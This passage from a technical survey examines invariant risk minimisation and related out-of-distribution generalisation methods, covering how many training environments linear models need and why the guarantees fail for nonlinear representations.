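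Tuning does not explain the whole difference between IRMv1 and ERM. Kamath and colleagues trained 100 networks per method with random settings and squared loss, and IRMv1 had a clearly lower test loss than ERM. But the network with the lowest IRMv1 training objective did worse in the test environment than always predicting zero. IRMv1 can therefore produce a network that largely ignores colour, but the experiment does not show that a user could identify that network from the training data.

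### Risk extrapolation

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) replaces the requirement of a common optimal classifier with one of equal risks. Its simpler version, V-REx, minimises

$$\sum_{e} R^e(f) + \beta\, \text{Var}\left(R^1(f), \dots, R^m(f)\right),$$

where $m$ is the number of training environments and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The other version, MM-REx, extends robust optimisation. It minimises the worst weighted sum of the training risks, where the weights add up to 1 but can be negative, down to a chosen limit.

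Negative weights extend the method to environments outside the training range. In Colored MNIST, every probability changes linearly with the rate of reversed colours, so the test environment, with a rate of 90%, is 8 times the 20% environment minus 7 times the 10% one. This combination gives the colour rule an error rate of 8 × 20% − 7 × 10% = 90%, which is its error in the test environment. It gives the shape rule an error rate of 25%, so a method that allows such weights will select the shape rule.

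V-REx and MM-REx used the same settings as IRM, and so relied on the test environment in the same way. They reached 68.7% and 66.1% in that environment, not clearly different from IRM. V-REx did better than IRM on harder variants in which the mix of labels, digits or shades also differed between the training environments. With the most unequal mixes, IRM never beat chance in a search over 340 random settings, while V-REx did so in only 2% to 24% of trials, depending on the variant.

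The paper proves that, for linear models, equal risks identify the label's causes if the environments include three different interventions on each input and leave the label's equation unchanged. But equal risks are the wrong goal if the label is noisier in some environments than in others. In the three-variable model, the causal rule has risks of 10 and 20. The only linear rule with equal risks is $Y = X_2$, which has a risk of 1 in both environments, so a strong enough penalty produces a rule that uses the effect instead of the cause. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* acknowledges this weakness and reports experiments on similar linear models in which IRM does better.

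### A game between environments

*Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2020) keeps IRM's constraint but reaches it through a game between environments. Each environment is a player with its own classifier, and the model predicts with the average of all the classifiers. Each player adjusts its classifier to reduce the averaged model's risk in its environment. Training continues until it reaches a Nash equilibrium, where no player can reduce its risk further by changing only its own classifier.

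If the classifiers are unrestricted, each player can move the average to any classifier by changing its own. At equilibrium, the average must therefore be optimal in every environment, which is IRM's constraint, so no gradient penalty is needed.

In the three-variable model, if the representation is $X_1$, the best weight is 1 in both environments, and any two weights that average 1 form an equilibrium. If the representation is $X_2$, the best weights are 0.952 and 0.976, so one player keeps lowering its weight while the other keeps raising its own, and there is no equilibrium. If the size of the weights were limited, they would settle at an average of 0.952, which is optimal in only one environment. The game changes how training enforces the constraint, but the result still depends on the representation.

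### The case for invariance today

Arjovsky and colleagues also argue for invariance without relying on causal graphs. Their example is the ideal gas law, which relates pressure, volume and temperature. It is hard to say which of these causes which, but the relation holds across experiments, which makes it useful for prediction. Similarly, they suggest that a relation that holds in several different environments is more likely to hold in the next one than a relation that varies between them.

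*Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, November 2026) applies this argument to language models, which learn to produce probable text. Lopez-Paz points out that a false statement becomes probable if the training text repeats it often enough. If one huge source repeated that Berlin is the capital of France but every other source contradicted it, we would dismiss the claim. Drawing on the philosopher Robert Nozick, he argues that agreement across independent situations is better evidence of truth than frequency, and he advises readers to frame a question "so its answer matches across situations."

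Lopez-Paz co-wrote the original IRM paper, so his essay defending IRM is not a sign of wider agreement. He concedes that the evidence for IRM over ERM was limited. He blames this partly on the labels and partly on the optimisation problem, which was hard enough to require approximations such as IRMv1. A label such as "waterbird" contains little information and doesn't show whether the model relied on the bird or on the water behind it.

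He suggests that language models could do better because they can write out their reasoning. In his proposed procedure, a model lists perspectives that might change the answer to a question, answers from each one, and extracts what the answers have in common. For a patient's symptoms, the perspectives might be those of a rheumatologist, a haematologist and an endocrinologist. If the answers have nothing in common, the model should decline to answer.

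The essay reports no experiments with this procedure. The procedure also differs from IRM because its environments are prompts to one model, not separately collected data. Lopez-Paz notes that such prompts cannot expose an error present throughout the training text, and that the written reasoning helps only if it reflects how the model reached its answer.

He names the "scaling hypothesis" as the main objection to his position. It holds that, with enough data, training would cover every correlation in every environment and need no separate principle of invariance. He replies that new environments keep arising, so models will always be used partly out of distribution. His reply gives a reason to want predictors that extrapolate, but it does not show that enforcing IRM's constraint on a limited set of training environments will find them.

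## How many environments does a linear model need?

Two training environments were enough for IRM to find the causal rule in the three-variable model, which has only one non-causal feature. With many such features, some combination of them may happen to have the same relation to the label in every training environment. Each extra environment adds a condition that such a combination must meet, so the number of environments a linear model needs depends on the number of non-causal features it has to rule out.

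### The theorem in the original paper

Arjovsky and colleagues assume that the label is a linear function of hidden causes $Z_1$ plus noise, and that the learner sees a linear mixture of $Z_1$ and other variables $Z_2$:

$$Y^e = Z_1^e\,\gamma + \epsilon^e, \qquad X^e = (Z_1^e, Z_2^e)\,S.$$

The noise has mean zero and is independent of the causes, but it may be correlated with $Z_2$. Some linear map must recover $Z_1$ from $X$. Unlike the corresponding theorem for ICP, this one doesn't need normally distributed data, a causal graph or particular kinds of intervention.

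Let $d$ be the number of inputs and $r$ the rank of a linear representation $\Phi$, which is the number of independent features it outputs. Suppose there are more than

$$d - r + \frac{d}{r}$$

training environments and they are in *linear general position*, a condition explained below. The theorem then states that if a single classifier is optimal on $\Phi$ in all the training environments, it is optimal on $\Phi$ in every environment in $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$.

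The proof counts dimensions. Write $v$ for the weights of the whole model and, with a slight change of notation, $\gamma$ for the causal rule in terms of the observed inputs. Up to a constant factor, the gradient of the squared error in environment $e$ is

$$q_e = \mathbb{E}\left[X^{e\top}X^e\right](v - \gamma) - \mathbb{E}\left[X^{e\top}\epsilon^e\right].$$

If the classifier is optimal on $\Phi$ in environment $e$, then $\Phi$ must map $q_e$ to zero, since otherwise changing the classifier could reduce the error. A representation of rank $r$ maps a space of only $d - r$ dimensions to zero, so the vectors $q_e$ from all the environments must lie in that space. Linear general position means that for every wrong $v$ these vectors span more than $d - r$ dimensions. No wrong $v$ can therefore satisfy the optimality condition in every environment, which leaves only the causal rule. Each environment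 contributes one vector and in this sense removes one degree of freedom.

With ten inputs, a representation of rank 1 needs 20 environments, one of rank 5 needs 8, and one of rank 9 needs 3. A higher-rank representation discards fewer directions, which makes it harder for a wrong predictor to pass the invariance test.

Arjovsky and colleagues also prove that, with enough environments, linear general position fails only for a set of input covariances that has measure zero, so covariances drawn at random from a continuous distribution would satisfy it with probability 1. But real systems have structure, and the paper's own three-variable model is an exception. The covariances of $X_1$ and $X_2$ with the label are $s$ and $2s$, so the feature $2X_1 - X_2$ is uncorrelated with the label for every $s$. The best weight on this feature is always zero, so the rule that always predicts zero satisfies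 the constraint however many such environments one adds. IRM rejects that rule only because its risk is high. Linear general position is sufficient for invariance to carry over, but IRM can succeed without it.

A larger gap separates the theorem from the method. The theorem assumes a representation of rank $r$, and Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that no result connects this rank to the objective that IRM minimises, so the minimiser could have a lower rank than the number of environments allows for. The theorem gives a reason to try the objective, but it doesn't guarantee how its solution will perform. It also doesn't cover the case where there are too few environments.

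Arjovsky and colleagues call the theorem pessimistic. They tested IRMv1 on simulated data with ten causes and ten effects of the label, in eight variants, some with scrambled inputs or a hidden common cause. For 20 inputs and a representation of rank 10, the formula requires 13 environments. The experiment used three, one of which also served to choose the penalty weight. IRMv1 still estimated the model's weights more accurately overall than ERM or ICP in every variant. They suspect that in such problems only the causal representation can match the average label in even two environments. However, a single number controlled all the differences between the simulated environments, and environments can vary in other ways.

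### The threshold in a Gaussian model

Rosenfeld and colleagues study classification in a model where one can find IRM's exact minimum. The label $y$ is $+1$ with a fixed probability $\eta$ and $-1$ otherwise. It produces $d_c$ invariant features and $d_e$ environmental ones:

$$z_c \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_c,\ \sigma_c^2 I), \qquad z_e \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_e,\ \sigma_e^2 I).$$

The mean $\mu_c$ and variance $\sigma_c^2$ are the same in every environment, while $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e^2$ depend on the environment. The input is a mixture of all these features, and the results in this section assume that the mixture is linear. The learner has unlimited data from each of $E$ environments. The target is the *optimal invariant predictor*, which is the best predictor that uses only $z_c$.

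Their Theorem 5.1 has two parts, both for linear representations:

- If $E > d_e$, then under mild conditions every representation that satisfies IRM's constraint with a non-zero classifier ignores the environmental features. The optimal invariant predictor is then IRM's minimum.
- If $E \le d_e$ and the environmental means are linearly independent, some representation satisfies the constraint, uses environmental features, and has a strictly lower risk than the optimal invariant predictor. IRM's minimum therefore relies on environmental features.

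The threshold comes from counting equations. For a single feature with mean $ym$ and variance $v$, the best weight in a logistic regression is $2m/v$. Now combine the environmental features into one number, $p^\top z_e$, where $p$ has length 1. Its mean is $y\,p^\top\mu_e$ and its variance is $\sigma_e^2$, so its best weight is the same in every environment if

$$\frac{p^\top \mu_e}{\sigma_e^2} = \text{the same constant for every } e.$$

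This is one linear equation per environment, and $p$ has $d_e$ entries. With $d_e$ or fewer environments and linearly independent means, a solution always exists.

### A case with two environmental features

Suppose there are two environmental features, every variance is 1 and the labels are balanced. The environmental means are $(2, 0)$ in the first training environment and $(0, 2)$ in the second. The direction $p = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ gives a feature with mean $\sqrt{2}\,y$ in both, so the same classifier is optimal in both. There is also one invariant feature, with mean $y$. The error rates, including those for a new environment with mean $(-2, 0)$, are:

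| Features used | Mean $(2, 0)$ | Mean $(0, 2)$ | Mean $(-2, 0)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant feature | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Environmental direction $p$ | 7.9% | 7.9% | 92.1% |
| Both | 4.2% | 4.2% | 71.8% |

The rule that uses both environmental features is the IRM solution. It is also the ERM solution among linear rules, because by symmetry ERM gives the two features equal weights. Since the linear rule with the lowest total risk already satisfies IRM's constraint, the constraint makes no difference here.

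Now add the environment with mean $(-2, 0)$ to the training set. A combination $a z_1 + b z_2$ of the environmental features has mean $2a$, $2b$ and $-2a$ (times $y$) in the three environments. As the variances are equal, a common classifier requires these means to be equal, which is possible only if $a = b = 0$. Mixing in the invariant feature doesn't help, because it adds the same amount to all three means. IRM's minimum is now the optimal invariant predictor, with an error of 15.9% everywhere. (The formal theorem also assumes a condition on the variances that equal variances violate, but this direct argument doesn't need it.)

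A third environment has this effect only if its mean is off the line through the means of the first two. An environment with mean $(1, 1)$ would not help, because the mean along $p$ is also $\sqrt{2}$ there. So having enough environments is not sufficient. In general, no environment's mean may be a weighted average of the others, even with negative weights allowed.

The second row of the table is an instance of Theorem 5.3. Under this theorem, when labels are balanced, a predictor based only on environmental features satisfies the constraint and beats the optimal invariant predictor in every environment where $\sigma_e\tilde\mu > \|\mu_c\|/\sigma_c$. Here $\tilde\mu$ is the largest constant for which the equations for $p$ have a solution. In the example it is $\sqrt{2}$, compared with 1 for the invariant feature. More environments make $\tilde\mu$ smaller. If each environment had a mean of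 length 2 along its own axis, $\tilde\mu$ would be $2/\sqrt{E}$, so with nine environments the environmental direction alone would have an error of about 25%. But adding it to the invariant feature would reduce the error from 15.9% to 11.5%, so IRM's minimum would still use it. The incentive to use environmental features disappears entirely only when there are more environments than environmental features.

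Rosenfeld and colleagues checked the threshold on simulated data with three invariant and six environmental features. A predictor that used only the invariant features was right 71.9% of the time, while one that used the environmental features could reach 99.8% as long as their link to the label held. With up to six training environments, IRM did about as well as ERM, and both failed when the link was reversed. With more than six, IRM did far better than ERM on the reversed data. With exactly six, IRM found the invariant solution in some runs, possibly because the bad solution is then a single point the optimiser can easily miss. Training was unstable and often collapsed to the ERM solution unless the researchers carefully tuned the penalty weight and learning rate.

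For these nine features, the theorem of Arjovsky and colleagues requires more than nine environments, while Theorem 5.1 requires more than six. Either requirement is hard to meet in practice. Photographs may differ in background, lighting, camera and many other ways, and Rosenfeld and colleagues expect real problems to have many more environmental features than environments. They show that similar limits apply to several alternatives to IRM, including V-REx's variance penalty.

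### Why classification can need more than a count

In the Gaussian model every feature can take any value in every environment, so the training and test data have the same support. Ahuja and colleagues, in their 2021 work on the information bottleneck, study what happens when the supports can differ. They assume that the label depends on which side of a hyperplane the invariant features lie on, apart from random label errors at a fixed rate, so the invariant features are fully informative.

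A linear regression can extrapolate beyond its training support, but a class label gives less information because it shows only which side of the decision boundary a point is on. Suppose that in training the first invariant feature, $z_1$, is always $-1$ or $1$ and the second, $z_2$, lies between $-1$ and $1$. The rules "$z_1 > 0$" and "$z_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}z_2 > 0$" then agree on every training example. They disagree at the point $(1, -3)$, and either could be the true rule. If the labels were instead the values of $z_1$ or $z_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}z_2$, the training data would be enough to tell the two rules apart.

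Ahuja and colleagues prove an impossibility theorem. If the invariant features are bounded in training, with a gap between the two classes, and can take values outside their training support, every deterministic algorithm will exceed the unavoidable error rate in some environment, however many training environments of this kind it has.

Even if the invariant features stay within their training support, the environmental ones may not. In the earlier example with $x_{\text{inv}}$ and $x_{\text{env}}$, every rule with $w_{\text{inv}} > |w_{\text{env}}|$ makes no training errors. No classifier can improve on zero errors, so all these rules satisfy IRM's constraint when the loss is the error rate, even with infinitely many training environments. ERM and IRM both succeed, even with rules that use environmental features, if the invariant and environmental features jointly stay within their training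 support, but both fail if the environmental features can leave it.

The proposed remedy is an *information bottleneck*, which selects the predictor whose output has the lowest entropy among those accurate enough. Entropy is, roughly, the average number of bits needed to record a value. Suppose $x_{\text{env}}$ agrees with $x_{\text{inv}}$ 90% of the time. A representation that keeps both features has an entropy of 1.47 bits. Keeping only the invariant feature reduces the entropy to 1 bit and still allows perfect accuracy, so the bottleneck selects that feature.

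The general theorem assumes that the invariant features are bounded, leave a gap between the classes, and stay within their training support at test time. It also assumes that the environmental features are a linear function of the invariant ones plus independent noise, so a predictor that gives them weight has a noisier output with higher entropy. Under these conditions, adding the bottleneck to either ERM or IRM gives a predictor that generalises, whatever the support of the environmental features at test time.

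A bottleneck alone can fail when the invariant features are only partially informative. Suppose the label records whether two binary causes differ, with some random errors, and an effect of the label copies it with fewer errors. Encoding the effect takes 1 bit and encoding the two causes takes 2, so the bottleneck and the training error both favour the effect. Ruling it out requires the invariance constraint. For linear regression with partially informative features, Ahuja and colleagues prove that IRM succeeds with or without the bottleneck if there are more than $2d$ environments in linear general position.

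They recommend combining the constraint and the bottleneck when one doesn't know which case applies, but their experiments support this only in part. To make training practical, they replaced the entropy with the variance of the output and the constraint with the IRMv1 penalty. These are the error rates on two small linear benchmark problems:

| Problem and number of environments | ERM | IRM | ERM with bottleneck | IRM with bottleneck |
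|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully informative, 3 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Fully informative, 6 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.02 | 0.43 |
| Partially informative, 3 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Partially informative, 6 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.19 |

On the fully informative problem, the combined method was perfect with three environments and close to chance with six. The theorem describes the exact minimum of the combined objective, and training evidently did not reach a comparable solution. Results on the partially informative problem fit the theory better, though they varied widely between runs. IRM was no better than chance with three environments and had the lowest error with six.

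### Methods that need fewer environments

IRM compares only the average label given the features across environments. Two groups showed that a method can work with fewer environments if it also uses the distribution of the features given the label. Their methods assume that, among examples with the same label, the invariant features have the same distribution in every environment. This assumption holds in the Gaussian model, but IRM does not require it in general, and the assumption fails when the mix of examples within a class changes between environments. The user must also know the number of invariant features.

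Wang, Si and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, propose two such methods for the linear Gaussian model. ISR-Mean has three steps:

1. Compute the average input among positive examples in each environment.
2. Find the directions in which these averages do not vary.
3. Train an ordinary linear classifier on the inputs projected onto those directions.

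In the worked case, if the inputs are the features themselves, the averages in the first two environments are $(1, 2, 0)$ and $(1, 0, 2)$. These averages vary along neither the invariant feature nor $p$, so two environments are too few here as well. Adding the third average, $(1, -2, 0)$, leaves the invariant feature as the only direction without variation. ISR-Mean needs $d_e + 1$ environments, like IRM, but avoids IRM's difficult optimisation problem.

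ISR-Cov uses covariances instead and needs only two environments if the variance of the environmental features differs between them. Among examples with the same label, subtracting one environment's covariance matrix from the other's cancels the contribution of the invariant features. In the worked case, if the variance of the environmental features were 4 in the second environment, the difference would be 3 for each environmental feature and 0 for the invariant one. With equal variances, as in the original version, the difference is zero everywhere, so the method can't tell the two kinds of feature apart. The method also relies on the model's assumption that all environmental features share one variance. If some of them had the same variance in both environments, the subtraction would cancel those too.

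Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Feature Matching*, allow more general covariances. The environmental features can have any covariance matrix within a size limit, as long as each environment adds its own random perturbation. Their algorithm divides the environments into small groups and uses a new group in each round. It finds the largest set of directions in which the covariances, given the label, match across the group, and discards the rest. Invariant directions always match, so the algorithm keeps them. An environmental direction may match by accident in one group but is very unlikely to do so again in the next.

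Each round reduces the number of remaining dimensions by a constant factor, so the number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of $d_e$, the number of environmental features. This guarantee holds with high probability, given unlimited data in each environment. In the same model, Chen and colleagues prove that IRM can still fail with $d_e$ or fewer environments, and that any linear classifier above a certain training accuracy is wrong at least half the time when the environmental means are reversed. They also mention a simpler algorithm that needs only a constant number of environments, but call it "extremely brittle" because it depends closely on the model.

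Having more classes can also reduce the number of environments needed. *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang and Balasubramaniam, 2023) extends ISR-Mean to $k$ classes and requires only about $d_e/k + 1$ environments. With 100 environmental features and ten classes, this is 11 environments instead of 101. The regression version still needs $d_e + 1$. For images and text, Wang and colleagues apply their methods to the features of a trained network, so the guarantees hold only if those features follow the linear model.

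### A recent claim without these conditions

Later work sometimes omits these conditions. Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, states that any solution to the IRM objective recovers the causal features if the environments are sufficiently diverse. The proposition does not require linearity, a minimum number of environments, a rank condition or overlapping support. Its proof cites "Theorem 1" of the IRM paper, which contains no theorem with that number. The relevant result is Theorem 9, which covers only linear data and representations and, as explained above, does not show that IRM's minimiser has the required rank.

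If "sufficiently diverse" is read as including whatever conditions are needed, the proposition is of little use to someone deciding whether two hospitals are enough or twenty. Later in the same paper, Fokoué lists the number of environments that IRM needs as an open problem. None of the paper's four simulations trains a model with IRM, yet Fokoué recommends IRM for detecting pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals. That task would normally use a nonlinear network, and Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that, under nonlinear mixing, a predictor can nearly satisfy IRM's penalised objective and still fail in new environments.

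## Why does the linear guarantee not carry over to nonlinear representations?

Arjovsky and colleagues designed IRM for neural networks, but their guarantee covers only linear representations. They hoped to extend it to nonlinear ones with the same counting argument, in which each training environment removes one degree of freedom. However, they could not formulate a "nonlinear general position" assumption and prove that it almost always holds, and they left the problem for future work. Rosenfeld and colleagues later argued that the counting argument is wrong for nonlinear models.

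### Why the counting fails

A linear model applies the same weights to every input, so one that ignores background colour in the training photographs ignores it everywhere. A nonlinear representation can use background colour for some inputs and not others. Suppose the training photographs come from many countries and show animals on grass, sand or city streets. A representation could output only the animal's shape for these backgrounds, and both shape and background colour for any other. On the training photographs, its output is identical to that of a representation that always outputs shape alone, so it satisfies IRM's constraint in every training environment. But for a photograph of a cow in snow, the model also uses the colour of the snow. Adding a snowy country to the training set would fix this case, but the model could still use background colour in photographs taken at night.

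IRM requires the derivative in its penalty to be zero in each environment. That derivative is an average over the environment's data, so each environment gives one equation. An unrestricted representation can have a different value at every input, so finitely many of these equations cannot determine it. They can still determine a function with a limited number of coefficients. A polynomial of degree $p$ in $n$ variables has on the order of $n^p$ coefficients, and the guarantee that Ahuja and colleagues (2020) prove for polynomial models uses a number of environments of that order. With 20 inputs and degree 3, that means thousands of environments.

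Nonlinear ICP avoids this difficulty because it only selects columns from a table, which leaves it finitely many subsets to choose from.

### A predictor that is invariant only near the training data

Rosenfeld and colleagues' Theorem 6.1 makes this precise in their Gaussian model, extended to nonlinear mixing. A flexible enough representation can undo the mixing and recover both the invariant features $z_c$ and the environmental features $z_e$. For brevity, we assume that each environmental feature has variance 1 in every environment, though the full theorem allows other variances.

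The proof constructs a predictor in three steps:

1. Choose a number $\epsilon > 1$. Around the mean $\mu_e$ of each training environment, draw a ball of radius $\sqrt{\epsilon d_e}$, where $d_e$ is the number of environmental features. Draw another ball around $-\mu_e$, because the examples with label $-1$ lie there.
2. Let the representation output only the invariant features when $z_e$ is inside one of the balls, and all the features when it is outside.
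3. Add the linear classifier that ERM would fit to all the features.

As a formula, the representation is

$$\Phi_\epsilon(x) = \begin{cases} (z_c,\ 0) & \text{if } z_e \text{ is in a ball,} \\ (z_c,\ z_e) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Inside the balls, the classifier multiplies its environmental weights by zero, so the model equals the optimal invariant predictor. Outside them, it equals the ERM predictor.

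The choice of radius relies on the fact that Gaussian data in many dimensions lie at nearly the same distance from their mean. The squared distance is the sum of $d_e$ squared normal variables, so its mean is $d_e$ and its standard deviation is $\sqrt{2d_e}$. With 1,000 environmental features, the mean is 1,000 and the standard deviation is about 45. If $\epsilon = 1.5$, the squared radius of each ball is 1,500, which is 11 standard deviations above the mean. The balls therefore contain nearly all the training data but cover only a small part of the space where a new environment could lie.

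### What the theorem proves

Let

$$p = \exp\left(-\frac{d_e \min\left(\epsilon - 1,\ (\epsilon-1)^2\right)}{8}\right),$$

which is an upper bound on the share of training data outside the balls. With $d_e = 1000$ and $\epsilon = 1.5$, it is about $2.7 \times 10^{-14}$. Theorem 6.1 has four parts:

- **Tiny penalty.** The average squared gradient in IRM's penalty is at most of order $p^2\left(c_\epsilon d_e + \overline{\|\mu\|^2}\right)$, where $c_\epsilon$ depends only on $\epsilon$ and $\overline{\|\mu\|^2}$ is the average squared length of the environmental means. If that average is 1,000, the penalty in this example is below $10^{-23}$. Multiplying it by 91,257, the penalty weight used for Colored MNIST, still leaves it below $10^{-18}$.
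- **Near-identity in training.** The predictor matches the optimal invariant predictor on at least a fraction $1 - p$ of the training distribution. On average, one would have to draw at least 37 trillion examples to find one on which the two differ.
- **ERM behaviour far away.** Take a new environment whose mean is at least $(\sqrt{\epsilon} + \delta)\sqrt{d_e}$ from every training mean and from the negative of every training mean. There the predictor matches ERM on all but a fraction $q = \frac{2E}{\sqrt{\pi}\,\delta}e^{-\delta^2}$ of the data, where $E$ is the number of training environments. With five environments and $\delta = 3$, the distance is about 134 and $q$ is about 0.02%.
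- **Worse than chance under reversal.** If such a distant environment also reverses the correlations strongly enough, the predictor's error rate is above $97.5\% - q$.

The result about reversal needs two further conditions. The weights that ERM gives to the environmental features must work reasonably well in each training environment. The new mean must also have the form $-\sum_e \alpha_e \mu_e$, with coefficients large enough that

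$$\sum_e \alpha_e \|\mu_e\|^2 \ge \frac{\|\mu_c\|^2/\sigma_c^2 + |\beta_0|/2 + \sigma_{\text{ERM}}}{1 - \gamma}.$$

Here $\beta_0$ is the classifier's intercept, $\sigma_{\text{ERM}}$ is the standard deviation of the ERM predictor's score, and $\gamma$ is close to 0 when ERM's environmental weights suit every training environment. When the inequality holds, the average score is at least two standard deviations on the wrong side of zero, so about 97.7% of predictions are wrong. Rosenfeld and colleagues estimate that the left side is typically around $d_e$ and the right side around $d_c + \sqrt{d_c + d_e}$, where $d_c$ is the number of invariant features. With ten invariant features and 1,000 environmental ones, the left side is around 1,000 and the right side around 42.

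The distance of 134 is larger than necessary. To bound how often a test point falls into a ball, the proof uses only the direction from the new mean to the ball, and it sets the variance in that direction to $d_e$. If the features have independent noise of variance 1, the variance in any single direction is actually 1. With the correct variance, a distance of about 43 is enough to make $q$ about 0.02%. Two means are typically about 45 apart if every coordinate of every mean is an independent standard normal draw. The corrected bound therefore applies to ordinary new environments from the same population, not just the distant ones covered by the published bound.

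The theorem is weak in low dimensions, however. With $\epsilon = 1.5$, the bound $p$ is 4.4% for 100 environmental features but 73% for ten, so the penalty need not be small with only ten.

### Risk extrapolation and other penalties

Only the bound on the penalty depends on IRM's objective. The rest of the theorem describes the constructed predictor, so extending the result to another method requires showing only that this predictor also has a small penalty under that method.

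V-REx penalises the variance of the risks across environments. The optimal invariant predictor has the same error rate in every environment. The constructed predictor differs from it on at most a fraction $p$ of the data, so its error rates lie within a range of width $p$. Their variance is therefore at most $p^2/4$, or about $1.8 \times 10^{-28}$ in the example. Rosenfeld and colleagues state that the same reasoning applies to several other penalties.

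A stricter test of invariance would not help either, because the constructed predictor violates invariance only on a fraction $p$ of the training data, where no reasonable test could detect the violation. Arjovsky and colleagues suggested that requiring invariance for nonlinear classifiers too should eliminate more of the non-invariant predictors, but it would not eliminate this one. Their assumption that the final classifier is linear also doesn't exclude the constructed predictor, because its final classifier is linear.

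This argument is only partly a criticism of IRM, because it applies to any method that judges a predictor solely by its outputs on the training data, including ERM with an unrestricted nonlinear model. In the same way, data from the farms with 300 to 600 millimetres of rain could not determine crop yields at 800. The theorem shows that invariance penalties do not remove this problem.

### Exact constraints and near-ties

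Theorem 6.1 concerns the penalised objective, which Rosenfeld and colleagues turned to because they found the solutions of the exactly constrained problem hard to characterise in the nonlinear case. The constructed predictor has a tiny but generally non-zero penalty, so the exact constraint would exclude it. The theorem therefore does not show what exact IRM would do with unlimited data. But no one can enforce the exact constraint in practice, because a finite sample gives only noisy estimates of the gradients.

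With a fixed penalty weight, the constructed predictor may even achieve the lower objective value. Outside the balls it uses the environmental features, which usually lowers the risk there. This reduction in risk is proportional to $p$, while the penalty is proportional to $p^2$, so the reduction exceeds the penalty once $p$ is small enough. But with 1,000 environmental features the reduction is only around $10^{-14}$, far too small to affect training, so in practice the objective does not lead a network to learn one predictor over the other.

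### When the environments overlap

Kamath and colleagues object that the example relies on environments that barely overlap, which lets the representation "memorize" the training environments. The proof depends on the overlap between the training data and the test data. It still holds when the balls around different training means overlap one another, but if the test points fall inside those balls, the predictor ignores the environmental features, as it should.

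Suppose a new environment exactly reverses the correlation in one of the training environments, so that its mean is $-\mu_1$. Its positive examples then lie where the training environment's negative examples lay, inside a ball. The constructed predictor uses only the invariant features there and does well, while ERM can do very badly. The predictor fails only if the new environment both reverses the correlation and moves the data outside the balls.

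Rosenfeld and colleagues accept that the failure would not occur if the training environments covered the space, but argue that ERM, or robust optimisation over the training environments, should then do just as well, so IRM would add nothing. Whether this is right depends on what the environments have to cover. In one place in the paper, they refer to covering "the full space of environments", but in the slides for their conference talk they refer to covering "the space of features".

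Colored MNIST shows why the difference matters. Kamath and colleagues reduce it to two inputs, one for the digit's shape and one for its colour, each with the value $+1$ or $-1$. All four combinations occur in training, so the training data cover the feature space completely and the trick with the balls cannot work. ERM still fails. On the two training environments, where colour disagrees with the label 10% and 20% of the time, it learns these predictions:

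| Shape and colour | ERM | Exact IRM |
|---|---|---|
| $+1$ and $+1$ | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| $+1$ and $-1$ | −0.31 | 0.50 |
| $-1$ and $+1$ | 0.31 | −0.50 |
| $-1$ and $-1$ | −0.89 | −0.50 |

When shape and colour disagree, ERM predicts from colour. In the test environment, where colour disagrees with the label 90% of the time, ERM's loss (half the mean squared error) is 0.985. Always predicting zero would give 0.5, and exact IRM gives 0.375, the same as in training. Minimising the worst training risk does not help, because colour is more reliable than shape in both training environments and is misleading in neither.

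The reply does hold if the training environments also cover the possible *relations* between features and labels. Suppose we mix the reversed environment with the other two in equal parts. Colour then disagrees with the label 40% of the time on average, compared with 25% for shape. ERM still gives colour some weight, but it follows shape whenever the two disagree, so it is right 75% of the time in every environment.

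IRM could therefore improve on ERM when the training environments contain the kinds of input that will occur at test time but only some of the possible correlations. How often real problems meet these conditions is an empirical question. High-dimensional photographs from a new place, for example, may well differ from the training data in both the kinds of input and the correlations.

Even infinitely many environments may fail to cover the possible relations. Kamath and colleagues prove that this can happen when the distribution changes continuously with a single number $\theta$ between 0 and 1 and the training set includes every environment with $\theta$ below 1/4. Suppose the link between shape and label stays constant up to 1/4 and then gradually weakens. Shape is then invariant across the training environments but not across those with $\theta$ above 1/4, and nothing in the training data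 shows that the link will weaken.

### What training finds

Theorem 6.1 proves that a bad predictor exists, but it does not show that gradient descent finds it. Rosenfeld and colleagues' experiment with trained IRM models tests their linear theorem instead. In the example with 1,000 environmental features, a million training examples have less than a one in ten million chance of including a point outside the balls. Gradient descent would therefore have no examples from which to learn to use the environmental features there. A network might ignore these features everywhere, or it might respond to them in new regions because of how it extrapolates, and the theorem does not show which is more likely.

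The networks trained on Colored MNIST were capable of learning nonlinear representations, and IRMv1 with suitable settings made them rely less on colour. Ahuja and colleagues found that IRM also did much better than ERM on a variant in which a hidden common cause links colour to the label, and on another that combines this with the original design. These results show that nonlinearity alone does not make IRM fail. However, the test images in these experiments have the same shapes and colours as the training images, so the results are not evidence against Theorem 6.1.

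Other work suggests that trained models can also fail without a distant test environment, by using environmental features on the training data itself. When a classifier gets every training example right, scaling up its outputs drives both the logistic loss and IRMv1's penalty towards zero. The penalty can therefore be close to zero for any classifier that fits the data perfectly, whether or not it is invariant. *Malign Overfitting* (2022) proves that, for linear models on such data, IRMv1 favours solutions with large margins. Nagarajan and colleagues showed that a max-margin classifier can give substantial weight to an environmental feature when the training set contains few counterexamples to it. Together, these results suggest that IRMv1 may end up close to the ERM solution when a model fits its training data perfectly. Both results are for linear models, so they are only suggestive for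 deep networks.

*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) treats whether the invariance objective singles out the invariant features given unlimited data, and whether a particular algorithm succeeds on a finite sample, as separate questions. If the environments can differ only in the means of the environmental features, and those means are the same in every training environment, no amount of data can identify the invariant features. The paper's positive results concern an invariant *subspace*, a fixed set of directions, so they do not cover representations whose behaviour changes from one region to another.

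In their slides, Rosenfeld and colleagues leave open whether anything can improve on ERM in the nonlinear case, and suggest that limiting the complexity of $\Phi$ might help. The predictor they construct is complicated. With five training environments and 1,000 environmental features, it has to store 5,000 coordinates for the centres of the balls and switch its behaviour at their edges. A limit on complexity could exclude this predictor, but would still have to allow a network that can separate the animal from the background.

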